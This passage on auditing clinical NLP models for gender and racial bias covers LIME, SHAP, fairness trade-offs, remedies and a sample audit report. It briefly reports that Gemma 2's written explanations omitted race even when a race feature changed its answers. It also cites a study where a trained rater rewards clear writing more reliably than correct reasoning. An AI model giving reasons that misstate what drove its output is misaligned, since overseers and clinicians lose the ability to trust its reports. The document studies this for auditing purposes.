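| He paced | 0.18 | 1/8 |
| (no words) | 0.05 | 1/32 |

Versions closer to the original get more weight because the aim is to explain this prediction, not the model's behaviour in general. In the example, the weight halves with each deleted word. LIME software uses a smoother formula.

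LIME then gives each word a coefficient and estimates the score of a version by adding a constant to the coefficients of the words still in it. It chooses the constant and coefficients that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ weight × (model's score − estimated score)²

Fitting to all 32 versions gives coefficients of 0.10 for both "paced" and "refused", 0.08 for "medication", 0.03 for "he" and 0 for "and". A nurse would see the two or three words with the largest coefficients.

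In the invented model, "refused" actually adds only 0.02 by itself, and its combination with "medication" adds another 0.12. LIME's formula only adds up weights for single words and can't represent a combination, so it divides that effect between the two words. It estimates 0.31 for the full sentence, where the model gives 0.32, and reproduces about 90% of the weighted variation in the scores (an R² of 0.90). The fit can be much worse on a long note full of negations, so the R² is worth reporting. *Development and multimodal validation of a substance misuse algorithm* reports the median R² for LIME explanations of 2,000 randomly chosen hospital encounters.

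LIME tries a random sample of the versions of a note that have words removed, because a real note has far too many to try them all. Two runs on the same note can therefore produce different lists of influential words.

### Shapley values: dividing the score between words

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. With text, the players are words. Imagine adding a note's words back one at a time, each in its original position, and recording how much the score changes with each addition. A word's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order of adding the words:

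φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

In this formula, i is the word, n is the number of words in the text, S is any set of the other words, |S| is the size of that set, and f is the model's score for a text containing only a given set of words. The sum runs over every possible S, and the part with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before i.

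Suppose a model scores an empty text at 0.10, "not" at 0.10, "aggressive" at 0.40 and "not aggressive" at 0.12.

| Order of adding | Change from "not" | Change from "aggressive" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "aggressive" | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| "aggressive", then "not" | −0.28 | +0.30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.14 | +0.16 |

The two values add up to 0.02, the difference between the scores for the full text and the empty text. This property makes Shapley values attractive, but they can also mislead. In this example, a display of only the words that raised the score would give "aggressive" as the reason for the score, even though the note denies aggression.

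A 20-word text has more than a million subsets of words, so the usual software, SHAP, estimates Shapley values for longer texts instead of computing them exactly. In *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models* (2025), a review of models that detect depression, 70% of the studies used SHAP as their main explanatory tool and 15% used LIME. The review attributes SHAP's popularity to its mathematical guarantees and calls it attractive for clinical use, where explanations must be "reliable and defensible". Those guarantees cover how SHAP divides a score among the words, not whether a word is a sound basis for the prediction.

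Different methods also produce different lists of important words. In *NLPGuard*, Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024) applied SHAP and Integrated Gradients to a BERT model that detects abusive comments on Wikipedia. Integrated Gradients measures how the score responds as the text's embeddings change gradually from a blank baseline to their actual values. The two methods' lists of the 400 most important words had 307 words in common. *Explainable AI-Enhanced Ensemble Protocol Using Gradient-Boosted Models for Zero-False-Alarm Seizure Detection* (2026) found much less agreement between SHAP and LIME on recordings of brain activity. Of all the features on either list, 24% were on both, compared with 62% of the words in the Wikipedia study.

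Researchers can check whether a list of words reflects what a model did by deleting those words and seeing whether the model's performance falls. Greco and colleagues did this for Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Performance fell markedly with both, though it fell faster at first with the words from Integrated Gradients. Each explanation took about 0.2 seconds with Integrated Gradients and 30 seconds with SHAP. At those speeds, explaining the 4,280 Utrecht texts would take 14 minutes with Integrated Gradients or a day and a half with SHAP. It would probably take longer in practice because those texts are far longer than Wikipedia comments.

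### Attention weights

When a transformer computes a word's representation, attention weights set how much information it takes from each word in the text. The weights add up to 1, and software can colour each word in a note by its weight, which looks much like an explanation of the prediction.

A large attention weight doesn't mean a large effect on the score. Suppose a model gives "he" an attention weight of 0.6 and "refused" 0.4, and the information it takes from these words would add 0.01 and 0.50 to the score at full weight. "He" then adds 0.006 and "refused" adds 0.20, although "he" has the larger weight. The standard small version of BERT also has 144 sets of attention weights, 12 in each of 12 layers, and someone has to choose which to display. After the first layer, the representation of "medication" already includes information from "he", so a large weight on "medication" may partly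 reflect the pronoun. An auditor should apply the same deletion test to attention weights as to any other list of words before relying on them.

### Models that people can read

Some models don't need a separate explanation. For example, the weights of a logistic regression on word counts show exactly how each word affects its predictions. Such models need not be much less accurate than more complex ones. On the McLean psychosis notes, a conventional classifier using TF-IDF did as well as a fine-tuned transformer.

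An exact explanation can still be hard to understand. The New England readmission model had a weight for each of 5,000 words. If "he" and "Mr" nearly always occur together, training can put their joint effect on one word, split it between them, or even give one a positive weight and the other a negative weight, and the predictions will be almost the same. A small weight on "he" is therefore poor evidence that gender has little influence on the predictions.

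Kaczmarek-Majer, Casalino and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining smartphone-based acoustic data in bipolar disorder*, distinguish post-hoc methods from models that are interpretable by construction. They count random forests among the latter, which seems too broad, since nobody could follow the 500 trees of the Utrecht benzodiazepine model by reading them. Their own method, fuzzy linguistic summaries, describes data in ordinary sentences. Mosteiro and colleagues cite the paper as work on the explainability of "text-based computational support systems" in psychiatry, but its text is the output. The input is acoustic data, such as loudness and pitch, which a phone app measured from patients' voices during calls.

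The method first clusters the calls, using the patient's known state (depressed, manic or well) where there is a label and similarity between calls where there isn't. The clusters for healthy periods then define "low", "medium" and "high". These categories are fuzzy, meaning that a call can partly belong to one. For example, if loudness in the healthy clusters has a first quartile of 40 and a median of 50, in invented units, a call at 38 is fully low, a call at 45 is low to degree 0.5, and a call at 55 isn't low at all. When several measurements describe the same quality, the method can take the smallest value, so a call that is low to degree 1 on energy and 0.21 on loudness level is low to degree 0.21 overall.

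Finally, software fills in a sentence pattern and calculates the sentence's degree of truth, T, from 0 to 1. One example, with T = 1, is that most calls in hypomania (a mild manic state) have low loudness compared with healthy periods. Kaczmarek-Majer and colleagues report that physicians found the summaries informative and that the results agree with clinical observation. But elsewhere in the paper they expect patients to speak louder during episodes, which conflicts with this example, so even summaries that are easy to read need checking.

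*PLENARY*, by Kaczmarek Majer and Díaz Rodríguez, converts SHAP values into sentences. It doesn't provide evidence about explaining predictions from notes, but its sentence format could be adapted for them. For a model that predicts violence, the output might be "in most notes about men, pronouns raise the score slightly", which would be more useful to an auditor than many bar charts.

### Reasons written by a language model

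A large language model can give a reason for its prediction in words, such as "the patient is at high risk because he is pacing and has refused medication". Although this is the easiest kind of explanation to read, it is also the hardest to trust. The model generates the reason one word at a time, like any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the reason matches the computation behind the prediction.

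In Ahsan and Wallace's experiment with Gemma 2, strengthening a feature associated with Black patients changed the models' answers, but no written explanation mentioned race. An auditor who relied on those explanations would have missed this effect. Written explanations can still suggest what to test. In the hospitalisation-risk experiment, for example, a model listed being bilingual as lowering a patient's risk. An auditor can change that fact and check whether the answer changes.

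Clinicians have mostly rated how good a model's reasons are. In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026), they compared 521 pairs of model responses on clinical accuracy and completeness, clarity, and organisation. The study tested whether an automated rater, whose scores guide the language model's training, scored the same responses higher. Where both the clinicians and the rater favoured one response, they agreed on clarity in all 152 pairs and on organisation in 70 of 72, but on clinical accuracy and completeness in only 147 of 205 (72%). A model trained with this rater may therefore learn to write well more reliably than it learns to reason correctly, so clear writing is poor evidence that its clinical reasoning is correct.

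*Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* (2025) comes closer to testing faithfulness. Three psychiatrists compared summaries of depression interviews without knowing which model had written them. The new model's largest advantage was in correctness, which included whether the symptoms described were in the interview. The summary is an intermediate step in predicting depression, so it is more likely to affect the result than a reason written afterwards. But the psychiatrists only judged whether the summaries fitted the interviews, which doesn't show whether the predictions depended on them.

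### What clinicians do with explanations

No study appears to have tested whether explanations of a model trained on psychiatric notes help clinicians notice bias. The closest studies use other kinds of data or come from other specialties, and they mostly measure approval of the explanations.

In *How to evaluate fuzzy linguistic summaries and fuzzy association rules*, a pilot study on bipolar and depressive disorders, 91.7% of respondents agreed that such interpretations of voice data would help psychiatrists in daily care. Respondents were more critical of how clear the sentences were and of the evidence behind them. The percentages are consistent with only twelve respondents.

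*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) reports interviews with cardiovascular staff about several kinds of explanation. Most liked SHAP charts, although one clinician admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Many said the charts fitted their clinical experience, and one approved because the top factor "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". That standard is reasonable in cardiology when the top factor is a blood test for heart failure, but it is worrying in a bias audit, because a stereotype that the model has learned from clinicians' notes will also match many clinicians' guesses.

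### An audit of an opioid misuse classifier

In *Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier* (2021), Thompson, Sharma and colleagues used both explanations and error rates to audit a classifier that detects opioid misuse in hospital notes. The patients were in general hospitals, so the evidence isn't psychiatric, although addiction is close to psychiatry. Thompson and colleagues used the classifier's original dataset of 1,000 cases and an external one of 53,974, from two health systems. They compared the share of misuse cases that the classifier missed among Black, Hispanic or Latinx, White and other patients, with bootstrapped 95% intervals.

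The classifier missed 32% of cases among Black patients and 17% among White patients. The missed Black patients had higher risk scores for readmission and death than the missed White patients, and a higher risk score for death than the Black patients whom the classifier had correctly identified. These scores show that the classifier overlooked patients who badly needed help, but they don't measure what happened to those patients as a result. *A fairness framework for natural language processing in substance use disorders* (Zhu, Mitragotri and Tamang, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the finding when it describes an association between missed cases and worse clinical outcomes.

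Thompson and colleagues then recalibrated the finished classifier, which removed the gap in missed cases with minimal changes in the other error measures. Zhu and colleagues describe the technique as setting a separate threshold for each group to equalise the error rates. *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier* shows roughly how moving a threshold affects this model across all patients.

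| Threshold | Misuse cases found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 86% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 78% | 72% |
| 0.60 | 56% | 82% |

For every 100 patients with misuse, lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.35 identifies 8 more of them and adds about 12 false alarms. The validation defined cases as patients who reported misuse on a questionnaire, so patients who didn't disclose their misuse aren't counted as missed.

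To see why the classifier behaved differently, Thompson and colleagues ran LIME on individual predictions and averaged the results by race. "Heroin" and "substance abuse" were among the top features in every group. These lists gave no sign that the classifier missed Black patients almost twice as often.

An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the classifier flags everyone whose notes contain "heroin" and nobody else. If the word appears in the notes of 83% of White and 68% of Black patients with misuse, the classifier will miss 17% and 32% of them, as in the audit. In every note that contains "heroin", LIME will correctly give it the same large weight. The miss rates differ because the word is absent from a larger share of Black patients' notes. Staff may have asked these patients fewer questions about drugs, or more of them may have misused prescription painkillers.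 LIME can only delete words that are in a note, so it can't list a missing one.

*Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management* (2026) cites this audit as evidence that researchers can measure and reduce this bias, but adds that such evaluations remain uncommon.

### What an average can add

Averaging explanations can reveal small effects that are easy to miss in a single explanation, although it did not reveal the cause in the opioid audit. The effects below are invented examples for a violence model. Each average includes every patient, with an effect of zero for notes that don't contain the word.

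| Word | Effect where it occurs | Share of men's notes | Share of women's notes | Average for men | Average for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "he" (the patient) | +0.03 | 100% | 0% | +0.030 | 0 |
| "she" (the patient) | −0.02 | 0% | 100% | 0 | −0.020 |
| "paced" | +0.10 | 5% | 5% | +0.005 | +0.005 |
| "refused" | +0.10 | 12% | 10% | +0.012 | +0.010 |

An explanation of one man's score ranks "paced" and "refused" well above "he", which may not be listed. But across the ward, men score 0.052 higher than women on average, and pronouns account for 0.050 of that difference. With a threshold of 0.25, the model flags a man who scores 0.27 but not a woman with the same symptoms, who scores 0.22.

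Averaging LIME coefficients over many notes also reduces random error. If sampling makes a coefficient uncertain by ±0.05 in one note, an effect of 0.03 cannot be distinguished from sampling error in that note. The average over 400 notes is uncertain by only ±0.0025 if the errors are independent.

Shapley values are particularly suitable for comparing men's and women's scores because each patient's values add up to their score minus a fixed baseline. If an auditor averages each word's value separately for men and women, the differences between these averages, summed over all words, equal the difference between the groups' average scores. By including only patients who did not become violent, the auditor can see which words give nonviolent men higher average scores than nonviolent women, which bears directly on false alarms.

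Greco and colleagues divided each word's total effect by the number of times it occurred, so that rare words with large effects would rank highly. On that measure, "paced" ranks above "he" in the table. An auditor who wants to explain a gap between groups needs the average over all patients instead.

### Finding protected words

NLPGuard automates the search for protected attributes among the words that most influence a model's predictions. Its first component uses an explanation method to rank words by their influence. The second identifies which of them refer to any of the nine characteristics protected by the UK's Equality Act, such as race, religion, disability and sexual orientation. The third changes the training data so that a retrained model relies less on those words.

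Greco and colleagues tested it mainly on the abusive-comment detector, not on clinical text. They had several kinds of annotators review the model's 400 most important words.

| Who decided | Words labelled as protected |
|---|---|
| A ready-made list of 51 words | 9 |
| Two experts, separately | 72 and 66 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 93 |
| Paid online workers | 108 |

The language model agreed with the experts more closely than the online workers did. It also labelled "headscarf", a proxy for a protected attribute, as related to religion. The ready-made list performed poorly, which is a concern for counterfactual tests because they usually start from such lists.

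Deleting the protected words from the training data and retraining reduced the number of protected words in the top 400 from 93 to 40. The F1 score, averaged over abusive and acceptable comments, rose slightly, from 0.815 to 0.828. Deleting every sentence that contained a protected word left 37 in the top 400, only 16 of which had been on the original list. The other 21 had moved up in rank, though some may have done so only because other words dropped out, since the list always has 400 places. The retraining data had no examples containing the 16 that remained, so BERT had probably learned those associations in pretraining.

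Greco and colleagues measured fairness by counting the protected words among the top 400. This method is a version of fairness through unawareness and doesn't measure error rates.

### Ordinary words and small effects

Explanations therefore reveal bias only to a limited extent. If a pronoun or the word "Black" has a large effect on a score, LIME or SHAP will probably list it, and any reader will understand the problem. A proxy for race or gender is harder to recognize, because the list shows that a word affected the score but not which patients the word describes.

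Annotators can recognise "headscarf" as a sign of religion because the connection is common knowledge, but none would say that "reddened" refers to race, even though it pointed to White patients in the Boston nursing notes. Clinical experience is unlikely to solve this, given how badly physicians guessed race from redacted notes. The auditor therefore also needs to calculate how much more often each influential word occurs in one group's notes than in another's, and then review the words that have both a large effect on the prediction and a large difference between groups. Some will be legitimate predictors, as "aggressive" may be, and no explanation method can be used to decide whether a ward should use them.

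Small effects are harder to detect. Suppose 200 words in a long note each raise the score by 0.0005 because they are slightly more common in notes about men. Together they add 0.10, which could move a patient from 0.20 to 0.30 and across the threshold. None of them would appear even in a list of the top hundred words, and LIME's random error would be larger than the effect of each one. Such effects are almost inevitable in some models. Sogancioglu and colleagues' violence model averages word embeddings, so deleting one word from a 2,100-word text changes the average by only about a two-thousandth of the difference between that word's embedding and the average of the rest.

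An auditor can test how much bias an explanation method misses by planting a known bias. The auditor takes a copy of the training data, relabels a random tenth of the nonviolent men as violent, and trains a test model on it. The explanations should now include more gendered words. The auditor then deletes those words from the notes, retrains the model and repeats the search. The new lists may contain only clinical words even though the test model still gives men higher scores than the planted labels can justify, or falsely flags more of them than a model trained on the original labels. If so, a list of only clinical words for the hospital's real model is weak evidence that the model is fair.

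## Choosing which unfairness to reduce, and reducing it

If an audit finds that a model treats men and women differently, someone still has to decide what to do about it. Common fairness measures conflict when one group has the outcome more often, so closing one gap usually leaves another open or widens it. Sogancioglu and colleagues asked clinicians which gaps matter most in psychiatry, then tested five remedies on the Utrecht violence notes.

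### Why the measures conflict

Suppose that 20 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women on a ward become violent, and that a model has the same error rates for both. It flags 60% of the violent patients and 10% of the others.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Violent and flagged | 12 | 6 |
| Not violent but flagged | 8 | 9 |
| All flagged | 20 | 15 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 40% |

This model satisfies both equal opportunity and predictive equality. Yet most of its flags are right for men but wrong for women, and nurses who notice this may start to ignore flags on women. To make the flags equally reliable while still finding six violent women, the model would have to cut its false flags on women from nine to four. The women's false positive rate would then be 4.4%, less than half the men's. Flagging equal numbers of men and women would also make the error rates unequal.

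A better model would not escape the conflict unless it were perfect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a proof by Chouldechova (2017) that the quantities are tied together for any classifier:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × true positive rate

Here p is the group's base rate and precision is the share of flags that are correct. On this ward, p ÷ (1 − p) is 0.25 for men and 0.11 for women. If precision and the true positive rate are the same for both groups, their false positive rates must therefore differ.

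The choice of fairness measure should depend on what staff will do after the model flags a patient, and it can change whether the model is judged fair. According to *Man and machine* (2026), studies validating risk tools for criminal justice have mostly compared precision between groups, and might have reached different conclusions if they had compared error rates.

### What eight clinicians considered fair

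In March and April 2024, Sogancioglu and colleagues interviewed six psychiatrists and two clinical psychologists, seven of them in the Netherlands and one in Turkey. Six discussed violence prediction and five discussed a model that recognises depression in notes, so three discussed both. The researchers said that the depression model would only alert clinicians, not make diagnoses.

Participants rated four measures on a scale from "not relevant" to "must be satisfied". The table gives the number who said each measure should or must be satisfied.

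| Measure | Violence (6 asked) | Depression (5 asked) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | 6 | 5 |
| Equal true positive rates | 4 | 5 |
| Equal accuracy (F1 score) | 3 | 5 |
| Same prediction after a gender-word swap | 0 | 5 |

For violence, three of the six participants called the word-swap test irrelevant and the other three said it might be important. Participants also chose between pairs of invented models that satisfied different measures. For violence, equal false positive rates were preferred in every such comparison. For depression, preferences were more even, with equal true positive rates slightly ahead.

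The clinicians cited the principle "first, do no harm" as the reason for their concern about false alarms. But they also wanted the violence model to miss as few violent men as possible, because men's aggression is typically more physical. They considered it unacceptable to miss more violent men to improve a fairness score, though missing more violent women might be tolerable. These preferences are hard to reconcile with their unanimous support for equal false positive rates. The easiest way to reduce false alarms among men is to flag fewer men, which usually means missing more of the violent ones. The rates could instead be equalized by flagging more women, but some of those women would then face needless restrictions.

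All eight stressed overall accuracy, and they often found it unacceptable to sacrifice accuracy for equality between men and women. If a model worked badly for one group, they wanted developers to improve it for that group rather than make it worse for the other.

One objection to hiding a patient's sex from the model is that symptoms can differ between men and women, so a model without this information may be both less accurate and less fair. The review *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* describes a study of people on Medicaid in which reweighing reduced racial bias in risk scores for postpartum depression more than leaving race out did.

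For depression, four of the five did not think it unfair for a model to use gender, yet all five wanted its prediction to stay the same when "he" was changed to "she". These answers may be compatible, because gender might help to interpret an ambiguous symptom, while a depression already documented in the note does not depend on the pronoun.

Participants raised some concerns that the four measures did not cover. They pointed out that psychiatric diagnostic criteria can be based on how a disorder appears in men. Half of them raised transparency and explainability, including telling clinicians how accurate a model is. Participants also agreed that audits should cover age and combined groups such as young women, as well as gender.

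Eight people are too few to establish what clinicians in general think. Even if the six had been a random sample, their unanimous answer would be consistent with as few as 54% of clinicians agreeing (the lower end of a 95% interval). The researchers instead recruited through departmental mailing lists and personal contacts, and seven of the eight participants were women. No patients took part. Some participants needed help understanding the questions, particularly the definition of the word-swap test. The answers also depend on the assumption that staff would respond to a flag with restrictions or medication. If a flag led only to an extra conversation with a nurse, participants might have worried more about missed cases than about false alarms.

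### Five remedies

A developer can try to reduce bias by changing the training data, the training procedure or the finished model's predictions. According to *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, of 267 clinical AI papers that tried to reduce bias, 66% changed the training procedure, 36% the data and 12% the predictions, and some did more than one. Sogancioglu and colleagues mostly changed the data.

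Data augmentation trains the model on the original notes and gender-swapped copies of them, as in the earlier experiments on the Boston notes, and leaves new patients' notes unchanged.

Neutral wording removes or replaces gender words. This time the researchers applied it to the test notes as well as the training notes, which guarantees a mismatch ratio of zero.

Reweighing changes how much each case counts and leaves the text unchanged. With the Utrecht base rates, each violent admission period counts as 1.32 periods if the patient is a woman and 0.80 if the patient is a man. The weights for non-violent periods stay close to 1.

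Another remedy, reject option classification, leaves the trained model's scores unchanged but uses the patient's group to decide cases near the threshold. With a threshold of 0.25 and an uncertain zone from 0.20 to 0.30, for example, the software might flag every woman and no man in the zone. A woman at 0.22 would then be flagged and a man at 0.28 would not. Mr A., at 0.31, would still be flagged. The developer chooses the adjustment using validation data. The method is easy to add to a finished model, but it openly treats patients with the same score differently because of their sex.

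Finally, a hospital can train separate models for men and women, so that a word like "angry" can count differently for each. But each model then has about half the data. The women's model at Utrecht had at most 166 violent periods to learn from.

### Results on the violence notes

The researchers trained and tested each version 50 times on different splits of the data. The ratios below are the women's rate divided by the men's, so 1 means the rates are equal.

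| Version | Mismatch ratio | True positive ratio | False positive ratio | F1 ratio | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Augmentation | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Neutral wording | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Reweighing | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Reject option | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Separate models | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

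The original model falsely flagged non-violent men 2.2 times as often as non-violent women. With gender-neutral wording, the model passed the word-swap test perfectly but still falsely flagged men 1.9 times as often. A hospital using only the word-swap test would have approved it. Separate models for men and women had one of the best false positive ratios but the worst mismatch ratio, because swapping the gendered words also switched the note to the other model.

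The F1 ratio is also a poor warning of unfairness. It was 0.92 before any remedy because the model produced more correct flags and more false flags for men, which largely offset each other in the F1 score.

Sogancioglu and colleagues recommend reweighing for violence prediction. It significantly improved the mismatch, true positive and false positive ratios without changing overall F1. They decided against the reject option because it lowered F1 from 0.61 to 0.59, and clinicians said in interviews that they opposed giving up accuracy. However, the difference between the two methods is small. The significance tests also overstate the certainty of small differences, because they treat the 50 results as independent even though all of them come from the same 4,280 periods.

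The true positive ratios may also overstate the gap between women and men. The researchers divided the lower rate by the higher one to keep every ratio from exceeding 1. If they did this separately in each test set, chance differences between the groups would lower the average. A test set had about 17 violent periods for women and 26 for men. With those numbers, a model with a 50% chance of detecting each period, regardless of gender, would have an average ratio of only about 0.8, so the 0.76 for reweighing may be closer to equality than it appears.

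More seriously, the paper reports ratios without the underlying rates, so readers can't check whether reweighing made the model miss more violent men, an outcome the clinicians called unacceptable.

The depression model used 715 notes from the Boston intensive-care database, so its results are weaker evidence about psychiatry. No remedy significantly improved the true positive ratio, the measure the clinicians preferred, which stayed between 0.79 and 0.81. But the original difference between men and women on this measure was not significant, so there may have been little to correct. The original model did falsely flag women significantly more often than men. Only the reject option significantly narrowed that gap, and it lowered F1 from 0.69 to 0.67. The researchers recommend augmentation or neutral wording, which reduced the mismatch ratio from 4% to zero without significantly changing F1.

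All these results come from one type of classifier, a support vector machine using averaged word embeddings, and may not apply to other types. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), a study of treatment for opioid addiction, found that adjusting thresholds reduced the racial gap in false positive rates for several models but increased it to nearly 15 percentage points for a neural network. A hospital therefore has to test remedies on its own model.

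### Why the model still falsely flags more men

With neutral wording, the men's false alarm rate was still 1.9 times the women's, down from 2.2 times. The listed gender words therefore caused only a small part of the gap.

Proxies for gender that are not on the word list are an obvious possible explanation. Sogancioglu and colleagues did not test the neutralised Utrecht notes for leakage, so nobody knows how much information about gender remained or whether the model used it.

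Different base rates could explain a gap of about this size. If flags were equally precise for men and women and the model found equal shares of their violent periods, Chouldechova's formula would give a false positive ratio of 0.57 at Utrecht. The original model found a smaller share of women's violent periods than of men's, which lowers the expected ratio to 0.39. The actual ratio was 0.45, which implies about 15% more false flags per correct flag for women than for men, though this is a rough estimate from averaged ratios. Someone who wanted equal precision could conclude that the same model was slightly unfair to women.

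Base rates don't make the gap inevitable, though. If the model responded only to behaviour, and non-violent men and women behaved alike, it would falsely flag both groups equally often whatever the base rates. Something in the notes of non-violent men must lead the model to score them as riskier than non-violent women.

Men's higher false positive rate may reflect a real clinical difference, such as more of them arriving with a history of aggression or drug use. If the model flags a man whose true risk is 30% and he doesn't become violent, he counts as a false positive even though the estimate was right. Staff may also have prevented an incident by calming him down. If the clinical difference is real, equalising the false positive rates would mean ignoring useful evidence.

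If staff report men's behaviour more readily than women's, that would instead be a reason to equalise the rates. The measured gap would probably also be too small, because some false flags on men would count as correct and some correct flags on women would count as false.

The published results don't show how much of the gap between men and women comes from proxies, clinical differences or reporting bias. An easy first step would be to compare false positive rates for men and women with the same diagnosis and the same record of earlier incidents. If the gap mostly disappeared, clinical differences would be a more likely explanation, although the record of earlier incidents comes from the same kind of form and may have the same reporting bias. To measure reporting bias, a hospital would need another source, such as independent observers recording incidents on a sample of shifts.

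### Training a model to discard the attribute

Adversarial removal tries to remove all information about a protected attribute, including proxies that nobody has listed. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, describe the standard method. One part of the model, the encoder, turns a text into a list of numbers. A classifier uses those numbers to predict the outcome, while a second classifier, the adversary, uses them to guess the attribute. The adversary is trained to guess as well as possible, while the encoder and the outcome classifier are trained to minimise:

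outcome error − λ × adversary's error

Because of the minus sign, the encoder scores better when the adversary guesses badly, and λ sets how much this counts relative to predicting the outcome. The software calculates the correction that would help the adversary, then reverses its sign before passing it to the encoder. Talukdar and colleagues applied this method to hate speech and found that a larger λ made the quality of explanations more equal between groups but modestly lowered the F1 score.

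Zhang and colleagues tried to remove information about gender from their version of BERT while training it on the Boston intensive-care notes. A new classifier could still predict gender from the model's representations of the notes with an AUC of 0.87, down from 0.92. Of 57 tasks, the number with a significant gap between men's and women's true positive rates fell from 13 to 9, and the number with a gap in false positive rates stayed at 20. When they tried to remove ethnicity instead, the number of tasks with a significant true positive gap for Black patients rose from 5 to 7.

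They suspect that the adversary was too weak for a model as large as BERT. They also applied it only during pretraining, before the model had seen any outcomes, so using it during fine-tuning might work better.

Other methods calculate which parts of the representation carry the attribute and delete them. Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, point out that such methods typically guarantee removal only against a particular kind of test. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) gives an example from chest X-rays. After a method designed to defeat linear classifiers was applied, a linear classifier recovered patients' sex from one model's representation with an AUC of 0.683, but a small neural network reached 0.994. An auditor should therefore test whether the attribute can still be recovered by a more powerful classifier than the one the method was designed to defeat.

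Removing all information about gender from a model's representation could also do harm. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, show that the resulting model must flag equal shares of men and women. If their base rates differ, the model's error rates generally can't also be equal. In one tabular dataset, where the researchers had deliberately widened the difference in base rates, removal cut the gap in flagging from 0.30 to 0.01 but raised the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.71.

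The method widened the gap in error rates in four of the seven prediction tasks and narrowed it in three, including both that used chest X-rays. An alternative removes the attribute separately among people with the outcome and people without it, so groups defined by the attribute can still have different base rates. It narrowed the gap in six of the seven tasks and reduced accuracy only slightly. This alternative would suit the Utrecht clinicians' preference for equal false positive rates, but it relies on the recorded outcomes, so any bias in the incident forms would carry over.

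Instructing a large language model may reduce bias more than changing its internals. Ahsan and Wallace told Gemma 2 not to make assumptions based on race, which significantly reduced the difference between its answers about Black and White patients in four of five clinical tasks. In the fifth, on cocaine abuse, the model overcorrected. Switching off the internal features linked to race had little effect on these tasks. But when the model only had to invent patients with cocaine abuse, switching off one feature lowered the share who were Black from 88% to 46%, while an instruction lowered it to 64%. A method that works on an easy task may therefore do little on real notes.

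No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested adversarial removal on psychiatric notes. The closest work uses a public collection of recorded interviews about depression. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025), 38.1% of the women and 24.1% of the men in the training data had depression, but the rates in the test data were almost equal, so a model that relied on gender would lose accuracy. The test data included only seven women and seven men with depression, so changing the prediction for one of them shifts the true positive rate for that gender by 14 percentage points. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) tried different prompts as a remedy on the same collection, which had only three Hispanic participants with depression. With so few cases, a remedy would need a very large effect to be detected reliably.

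## Deciding whether a text-based model may be used, and checking it afterwards

Remedies rarely remove every disparity between groups, so a hospital that has audited a model usually has to decide whether the remaining disparities are acceptable. That depends on what staff will do when the model flags a patient. An audit report should therefore state the planned response before it gives any error rates.

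### An audit report for one ward

The short report below describes an invented model that predicts violence on a single ward. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, and each gap is the men's rate minus the women's.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | At the end of an adult's first day on this ward, estimate the risk of a reported violent incident in the next four weeks |
| Possible responses to a flag | (a) Restrictions or medication; (b) a conversation with a nurse |
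| Notes used | Admission and nursing notes from the past 28 days, all written by staff |
| Test data | 1,000 admissions over four years: 520 of men (62 with violence) and 480 of women (36 with violence) |
| Attribute tested | Sex |
| Attributes not tested | Ethnicity, religion and first language, because the hospital has no fields for them |
| False positive rate | Men 12.0%, women 6.1%; gap 5.9 points (2.2 to 9.6) |
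| True positive rate | Men 50%, women 42%; gap 8 points (−12 to 29) |
| Leakage | A second model predicts sex from neutrally worded notes with an AUC of 0.81 |
| Word swap | 60 of 1,000 predictions change, and in 41 of the 60 the model flags only the male version |
| First remedy: neutral wording | False positive gap 5.4 points |
| Second remedy: reweighing | False positive gap 3.3 points (−0.3 to 6.9); the model finds 3 fewer violent men and 1 more violent woman |
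| Largest acceptable false positive gap | 5 points for response (a), 10 points for response (b) |
| Who set the limits | Two psychiatrists, two nurses, two former patients and a lawyer, before the test |

The ward can't use this model to decide on restrictions. Reweighing reduced the gap to 3.3 points, but the interval reaches 6.9, above the limit of 5. If the true gap is 3.3 points, showing that it is below the limit would require narrowing the margin from ±3.6 points to about ±1.7, which takes roughly 4.5 times as many admissions, or 18 years' worth.

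For a conversation with a nurse, the whole interval is below the false-alarm limit of 10, so the reweighed model meets that limit. If the model scored Mr A. at 0.31 and the threshold were 0.25, a nurse would talk with him, and he would lose little if the flag was wrong. The panel had to set both limits before seeing the results, because afterwards it would have been tempted to choose 7.

Nobody knows whether the model detects violence equally well in men and women, because even after reweighing, the gap in true positive rates is uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction. The panel can reduce the danger by requiring staff to carry out their ordinary assessment of patients the model does not flag. It should also keep the "not tested" row near the top of the report, because a reader who sees results only for sex may assume the model also passed for ethnicity.

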